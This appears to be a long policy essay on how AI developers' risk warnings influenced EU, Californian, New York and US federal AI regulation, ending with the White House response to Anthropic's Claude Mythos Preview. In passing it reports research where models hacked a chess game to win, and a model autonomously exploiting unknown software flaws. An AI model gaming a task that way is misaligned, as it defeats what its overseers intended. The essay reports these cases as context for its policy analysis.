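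The participants didn't all have the same access. The developers attended separate workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that campaign against corporate influence, complained in 2025 that other participants had far fewer chances to speak and often had to submit questions online and vote on them. The AI Office could answer that the developers would have to carry out the code and knew things about their models that nobody else did, but information capture usually begins when regulators depend on companies for such knowledge.

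Birhane and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say the drafters weakened the code at every stage until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts support them on discrimination. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks every signatory would have to examine. By the third, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final code of 10 July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

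The first three risks are the ones that frontier developers talk about most. Their selection is the best European evidence for Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bengio and several of the other experts had independently worried about those risks, and because other articles of the Act cover discrimination in hiring and credit. The fourth risk, manipulation, fits the complaint less well, because the experts kept it in the code even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own safety framework in April 2025.

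The developers' influence is clearer in how the code manages these risks. The experts built on the developers' own practice by requiring a company to write a safety framework that ties safeguards to levels of risk. Anthropic had introduced such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one.

In Europe, such a framework became a way of meeting a legal duty, whereas Yew and Judge had warned that frameworks might replace legal duties. The code also requires more than most companies were doing. A signatory must usually bring in independent evaluators, and must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days. But each company still decides what level of risk it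 considers acceptable, subject to the AI Office's review, so the part of self-regulation that critics liked least has partly survived.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the whole code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

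Mistral had announced its support for the code a week after Mensch joined dozens of other European chief executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A company can want a law delayed and still sign its code once it concludes that the law is coming. Signing was also easier for a company that already had a safety framework, so the signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence of how much the code demands of them.

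### The Omnibus and the Commission's new powers

The Commission rejected a pause in July 2025, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. European businesses and the Trump administration had both been pressing for lighter rules, and the late standards gave the Commission a reason it could defend publicly for making some concession.

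The changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

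The Omnibus also added a ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. An April note by the Council of the EU (2026) records that the negotiators had agreed to word the ban narrowly so that it didn't catch harmless systems. Around the turn of the year Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people at users' request. Legislators could see the harm for themselves and acted within months. This episode fits the view that regulators act on their own assessments better than anything else in the Act's history.

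Mensch and the other executives had wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models too, but the EU didn't do so. The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

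As a result, the Commission can now act against a model that might help someone build a weapon, while the duties on software that screens job applicants are still more than a year away. The simplest explanation is that the code for models was finished and the standards for high-risk systems were not, although anyone who believes that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from present harms would also have predicted this gap. Developers contributed to it, largely apart from their warnings, because they had already written safety frameworks that could be adapted for the code. The hiring standards had no comparable starting point.

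The Commission had to write these rules before it could insist on examining a model. Some European officials have since gained experience of frontier models through the developers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says that since May 2026 the company has worked with EU and national cyber agencies to provide them with its most advanced cyber models. An agency that has used such a model can judge it better than one that has only heard a speech about it, but OpenAI decides which models to offer. Under its new powers, the Commission can choose a model and require the developer to give it access.

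## California's frontier AI bills and its chatbot law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California can regulate them without waiting for Congress. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from the city, introduced SB 1047, which would have set binding safety duties for developers of the largest models. The bill's successive drafts and the companies' letters about it are public, so readers can compare what developers requested with what legislators changed.

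### What SB 1047 would have required

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, none of them an AI developer: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

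The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The operations threshold was about ten times the computing used for any existing model, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

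The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down, and couldn't have released it if the risk was unreasonable. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident and, from 2028, would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen all this. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Those limits would have been at least $10 million and $30 million for any model the bill covered.

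The committee's staff, who worked on the bill's text, used the developers' warnings to justify it. They opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies pointed out that the companies acknowledged the risks. They also quoted the extinction statement and named the chief executives who had signed it. They argued that the bill's duties were not onerous, because they resembled what developers already claimed to do.

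But California lawmakers were interested in catastrophic AI risk long before 2023. According to the same analysis, the legislature in 2018 endorsed the Asilomar principles, a list drawn up at a 2017 conference that describes the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential. Hassabis had also endorsed the principles, so developers were part of that discussion too.

### Anthropic's requests and OpenAI's opposition

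On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would not support the bill without substantial changes. Anthropic thought future models were very likely to be capable of catastrophic harm, but objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had happened, because nobody yet knew which practices worked. It proposed instead that each company write and publish its own protocol. The state could punish a company for not having a protocol or for lying about it, and the company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

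Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and many of them match Anthropic's letter. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, removed a rule on uniform pricing and the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The quality of a company's protocol would now count in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model would have no duties. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

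Anthropic did not get every change it requested. It had asked for 15 days to report incidents and for an end to the requirement that cloud providers identify large customers. Anthropic (2024) complained to Newsom on 21 August that neither provision had changed. The bill also kept the Board of Frontier Models, expanded it from five members to nine, and gave it the power to issue binding rules for auditors.

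Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). He also had other critics to satisfy. Calvin credits start-ups and larger companies with the change on pricing and presents the $10 million limit as protection for open-source developers. Even so, Wiener's own statement, the 23 days between the letter and the amendments, and the figure they share are much better evidence of influence than a similarity of subject would be. That influence weakened the bill. Critics who think Anthropic wants expensive rules to hold back competitors would have expected it to ask for a stronger bill, although it was content with a threshold that few companies could reach.

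Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was "not certain of this". It repeated that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that chemical and biological weapons were a matter for national security agencies and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The letter can't explain the main amendments, which came before it, and OpenAI requested no others in it. However, OpenAI mentioned several months of discussions with Wiener's staff and may have asked for changes then.

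Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing 15 months earlier, and SB 1047 did not require a licence. His position is consistent if he meant that only a national or international body should regulate frontier models. But the federal bill that OpenAI endorsed in its letter would give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a much weaker measure than creating a licensing agency.

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, though it could have applied to his company xAI, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but of the three companies, only Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it said it supported the bill's goal. Whether a company agreed that a risk existed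 was evidently a poor predictor of its position on a law.

### Newsom's veto

Companies that had not warned of catastrophe also lobbied. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto it. On 19 August, in a letter on the site of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The state Senate gave final approval by 30 votes to 9 on 29 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

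Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He mainly objected that it selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large models. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

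However, Newsom accepted Wiener's premise and wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but he publicly rejected its main argument. He answered "I disagree" to those who said California had no role in national security risks from AI. What he wrote was closer to OpenAI's other argument, that the bill threatened California's lead, but Andreessen Horowitz and the members of Congress had made that argument too.

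A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and adds a revenue test. His objection to thresholds therefore can't have been decisive by itself. The bigger difference is that SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's compulsory audits, its ban on releasing a dangerous model and its requirement that developers be able to shut one down. Newsom may have vetoed the first bill and signed the second because he was mostly worried about the burden on companies, or because he had found the evidence more convincing in the meantime.

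### The working group's evidence

In September 2024, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise him on AI. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Cuéllar joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic in early 2026, after the work was finished. The wider group of writers and reviewers was varied, and included Yoshua Bengio as well as Deborah Raji, who had warned in 2023 that licensing would entrench large companies.

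*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers, came out in draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. It endorsed no bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would have to publish information about their models and outsiders would have ways to check it.

The group relied heavily on developers' own system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests, to show that the danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning level for assisting cyberattacks. The group also cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 model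 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and research in which models tried to win at chess by hacking the game.

A system card that reports a danger is a risk warning, so the developers' warnings contributed to the official assessment. California had no institute that could run the same tests, and the group drew its general account of the risks from the international safety report that Bengio led. But a system card is better evidence than a speech, because it describes particular tests and because, under the companies' own policies, a bad result can require them to add costly safeguards.

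The group also used ExxonMobil as an example of why the state shouldn't depend on such documents. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly cast doubt on it, and outside assessment might have exposed the difference. Bommasani and colleagues said they weren't accusing AI companies of the same motives. But they noted that developers averaged only 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks, in an openness index based on the companies' own submissions.

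### Three provisions of SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The version that the state Senate passed unanimously in May included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it didn't require developers to publish safety plans. Wiener added that requirement in July, three weeks after the working group's final report. The bill can therefore be compared before and after the report, and that kind of evidence was missing in Washington.

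The bill's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they matched the bill's provisions one by one to passages in the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also says the law adopts key elements of the report. But two of the three sponsors had promoted SB 1047, which contained stronger duties, a year earlier, so they didn't need the report to give them the idea. Quoting the governor's own experts made it awkward for him to issue a second veto. The report probably did more to make the bill acceptable to Newsom than to supply its contents.

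Anthropic's letter of July 2024 makes it possible to compare three provisions with an earlier request from a developer.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm; goes to a state division | Company chooses the contents and publishes it; penalties for having none or lying about it | Publish risks, safeguards and how they relate | Company publishes its own framework and must follow it |
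| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, with some duties extending to contractors | Employees only; limited to breaches of the plan and false statements about it | Consider covering dangers that break no law; weigh the cost of including contractors | Employees whose work concerns serious risks; covers catastrophic dangers as well as breaches |

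The safety plan requirement is consistent with every possible source. The leading developers already had such plans and had promised in Seoul to publish them, and the working group wanted more disclosure. The sponsors described the duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". For a company that already had a plan, the main change is that the attorney general can now seek a penalty if the company breaks it, up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

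The 15-day deadline for incident reports is some evidence that Anthropic influenced the clause. Anthropic asked for 15 days in 2024 and didn't get it, but the next bill included it. The working group recommended incident reporting, but its principles on the subject set no number of days. Wiener's staff could also have copied the figure from existing rules. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report most serious incidents, and American drug companies have 15 days to report serious unexpected side effects. The match is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than a match on an unusual figure, such as 11 days, would have been.

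The law's whistleblower protections follow Anthropic's position on who is covered, since they exclude contractors, but follow the working group's on what can be reported. Anthropic had wanted to protect only reports of false statements and violations of safety plans, whereas the law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has kept to its plan.

Anthropic also did not get shared liability after a catastrophe, the rule it had called the core of its 2024 proposal. The working group had recommended that the state be able to adapt thresholds over time, but the bill's provision for this got weaker as it advanced. The sponsors' letter describes a draft in which the attorney general could update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final text, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of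 Technology only recommends changes each year. A summer draft would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement. The Senate's analysts list eight opponents, all business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, but do not say who obtained these changes.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 and suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law includes part of what OpenAI wanted, since it lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own, but it doesn't give the EU code the same status.

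Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments and too late for the endorsement to have shaped the text. It credited the working group and welcomed disclosure rules in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The sponsors used developers' warnings to support the bill, arguing that "large AI developers themselves warn" of serious risks. But Anthropic's most traceable contribution was to limit what the state requires in response to those risks.

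### The chatbot law as a comparison

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243. It regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs over time. If a user could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must make clear that it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

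Reported deaths prompted California's chatbot law, SB 243, and chief executives' warnings about extinction played no visible part in it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and Steve Padilla, a state senator from San Diego, introduced the bill three months later. Garcia publicly supported it. In August 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death.

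So the same legislature and governor, in the same autumn, regulated an AI product without developers first warning that it might cause a catastrophe. The case for developers' influence would look much stronger if California had passed laws only about the dangers they stressed. Newsom's veto message gives more examples. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and he mentioned deepfakes, misinformation and online privacy among the risks that lawmakers had addressed that year.

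SB 243 is an imperfect comparison with SB 53, however. Legislators could hear from a bereaved mother about chatbots, but an AI-designed pandemic has not happened and so has no witnesses. Protecting children also attracts support from politicians who dislike other regulation. The laws affect different companies, since SB 243 has no computing-power or revenue threshold and also covers small operators. Developers' statements were not entirely absent from the chatbot debate. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but this admission concerned existing harm and came seven months after Padilla introduced his bill.

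On both frontier AI and companion chatbots, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one. Before SB 243 reached him, it lost a requirement for outside audits and a ban on rewards designed to keep users talking, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media withdrew its support. The day he signed it, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a ban for minors. California's governor and its technology industry can evidently produce this result whether or not the companies concerned have warned of catastrophe.

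A narrower possibility is that a bill based on forecast harm needs more help to become law than one based on a reported death. SB 243 became law on the first attempt, while the catastrophic-risk bill needed a second attempt, an expert report and much lighter duties, even though companies it covered supported its premise. Because the evidence and the duties changed at the same time, the two cases can't show which mattered more to Newsom.

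### New York, Illinois and California's later bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a computer scientist, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Their version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

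Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the bill that month as too broad and said its fines could threaten smaller companies. Bores disputed this because the bill applied only to developers that had spent heavily on computing. David Sacks later blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", but the company had objected to the New York bill and endorsed the Californian one only in that bill's last week before the legislature.

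Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amendments, which followed early in 2026, used much of SB 53's language, dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law while calling for a federal one. Once California had a statute developers could accept, a governor seeking a compromise could copy it, and the companies had less need to renegotiate each clause.

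Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Bommasani and colleagues had noted a year earlier that Illinois lawmakers were considering published safety protocols and annual outside audits. This was well before the developers' most dramatic warnings of 2026. The developers were divided in Illinois too. That spring, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed a separate bill, SB 3444, which would have protected a developer from liability for a catastrophe it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published safety reports.

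California lawmakers again considered who should check AI developers in SB 813 and AB 1405, which were before them in 2025 and reached a decisive point in September 2026. SB 813, sponsored by the non-profit Fathom and first proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney, would in its original form have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The idea resembles the regulatory market that Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2020, and Anthropic had mentioned "a system of private regulators" as one option in its 2024 letter to Newsom. Those earlier proposals show that the idea had support inside a developer, but Fathom's sponsorship is the more direct link to the bill.

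As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened SB 1047's auditing rules in June 2024. By September 2026 she had therefore been interested in auditors for at least two years, and she had pursued that interest while most of the large developers were fighting SB 1047.

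### The federal attempt to override the states

Several of the same companies wanted Congress to replace state rules. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, calling ten years far too long and proposing a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

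Anthropic's disagreement with OpenAI was mostly about what should happen before Congress acts. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said that frontier safety was best handled at the federal level, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom gave a similar reason for signing the bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he offered it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". If he meant this, federal inaction helped cause the state law, and OpenAI's argument for leaving the subject to the federal government may have become less persuasive as that inaction continued.

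After a second attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them but exempt state protections for children. The proposal would therefore have protected laws like SB 243 more than laws like SB 53. The administration's stated reasons were the cost of 50 different sets of rules and competition with China. Companies that supported preemption had also used these arguments, neither of which depends on a warning of catastrophe.

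In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework with the same aim. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force while Congress considered the framework. By mid-2026 the most developed proposal was the draft Great American AI Act, which combined preemption of state law with federal rules on frontier models. Developers would no longer have faced the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI complained of in 2024, but they would have had to follow federal rules derived from the state bills that OpenAI had opposed.

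## Claude Mythos Preview and the White House plan to vet models

In March 2026 the Trump administration was asking Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it refused to put on general sale because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. By early May the administration was working on an executive order that would have federal officials examine the most capable models before public release. Of all developers' warnings, this one is the most likely to have influenced a government, because the administration had opposed such rules on principle.

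The administration also distrusted Anthropic. David Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering the previous October. In early March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The two sides had fallen out over Anthropic's limits on military uses such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the dispute went to court.

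### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. In tests, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this skill to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic concluded that a general release could speed up attacks, so it decided to give the model to a small number of defenders first.

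Anthropic announced the decision on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

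In this announcement, Anthropic said governments had an essential role in assessing and reducing the risks, offered to help, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. It did not ask for a law or for government review of new models.

Anthropic's own safety policy also did not require it to withhold Mythos, according to the company's system card. Under that policy, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low from chemical and biological weapons, from models that act against their developers' wishes, and from the automation of research. The decision that alarmed governments was therefore a separate judgement about cyberattacks, which Anthropic made outside the kind of written framework that Yew and Judge think regulators rely on too much.

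Withholding the model made Anthropic's warning more credible, because the company gave up some of the income from its most capable model. A company that only talks about danger loses little by exaggerating. But Anthropic's loss was limited, because partners would pay for Mythos once their credits ran out, and a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the company's other products.

### What officials heard before the announcement

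Anthropic had privately warned American officials at least a month before 10 April, according to Fortune (2026), which credited Axios. That would put the first warnings around 10 March or earlier, close to the Pentagon's designation. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured store of files. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Officials and AI executives also told Axios that OpenAI and others would soon release models with similar capabilities.

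Vice President JD Vance then held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account in May, in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vance was alarmed that attackers could use the new models against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments couldn't protect. "We all need to work together on this," he told Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also joined the call. Vance had told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

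The date of this call matters because a call after 7 April could have been a response to the public announcement. According to Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, CNBC reported on 10 April that the call took place a week before the release. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* also dates it to the week before. If the Journal is right that the call took place in April, it was in the first few days of the month. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* implies that it came later in April, which conflicts with CNBC's report.

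The public announcement therefore didn't cause Vance's alarm. The Journal attributes it partly to a White House briefing on what the latest models could do, but doesn't identify who gave the briefing or what it was based on. The briefers may have relied on Anthropic's description of its own tests, in which case the company's warning reached the vice president almost directly. They may also have drawn on tests by the government, which would mean his alarm rested partly on an official assessment. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had given Mythos to outside groups, including "government organizations", for testing, without naming them.

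### The meeting with the banks

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event, so the meeting was less of an emergency than the headline suggests. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

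This is the most direct link between the warning and an official action. The officials acted on the day the model was announced, so they must have relied on private information. They also urged the banks to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald (2026). Critics who think that warnings serve as advertising could cite this as a strong example, although a bank that fears a new way of finding flaws has good reason to use it first.

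However, the meeting led to no rules, written record or public statement, as the law student Ovais Rehman Shah points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that the officials were responding to a private technical briefing whose factual basis nobody has documented, so the banks couldn't check the grounds for the warning. They might still be liable if they ignored it and hackers later broke in. Shah wants regulators to give participants a confidential written summary. Such a summary would also help establish whether officials had tested the company's claims or only repeated them.

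On 10 April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own, based on its own tests. Hassett may have been describing a private understanding or taking some credit for a choice the company had already made.

### From access to a plan for review

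The White House was still deciding how much of the warning to believe when Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, on 17 April, ten days after the meeting with the banks. *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that a Trump adviser had told Axios the matter had gone to Wiles to hear Amodei out, decide which claims were nonsense and plan what to do. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to the model.

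Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by the end of April, officials were working on ways for agencies to get around the supply-chain designation and use Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was already using Mythos to look for flaws in government software. The administration also asked Anthropic to delay giving the model to more companies, according to the Journal.

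The New York Times reported on 4 May that the White House was considering an executive order on new models. A group of officials and technology executives would design the vetting process, and one option was a formal government review before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. According to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, the plan drew on Britain's approach, and the White House had already described it to the three companies. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed such agreements in 2024.

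Hassett described the most demanding version of the plan on 6 May. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that models which might create vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and a similar rule for AI would be close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. According to MeriTalk, Hassett added that the process would probably apply to Mythos first.

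His remarks alarmed the administration's allies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that opposes heavy regulation, told the Journal that an FDA-style approach would upend the president's policy. Wiles wrote on X the same day that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". An official told reporters that talk of an order was speculation until Trump announced one.

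### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

On 19 May the White House showed companies a draft order that asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already on their way, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of ...".

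Sacks had called Trump that day to object. He had left his White House post in late March but still had influence with the president. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made similar calls, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI supported the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the opponents found allies on the staff of Hassett's National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Hassett and Vance were two of the officials who had sounded most alarmed, but they didn't have their own offices fully behind them. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted", according to *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

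Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing or preclearance, which would have made the process resemble drug approval.

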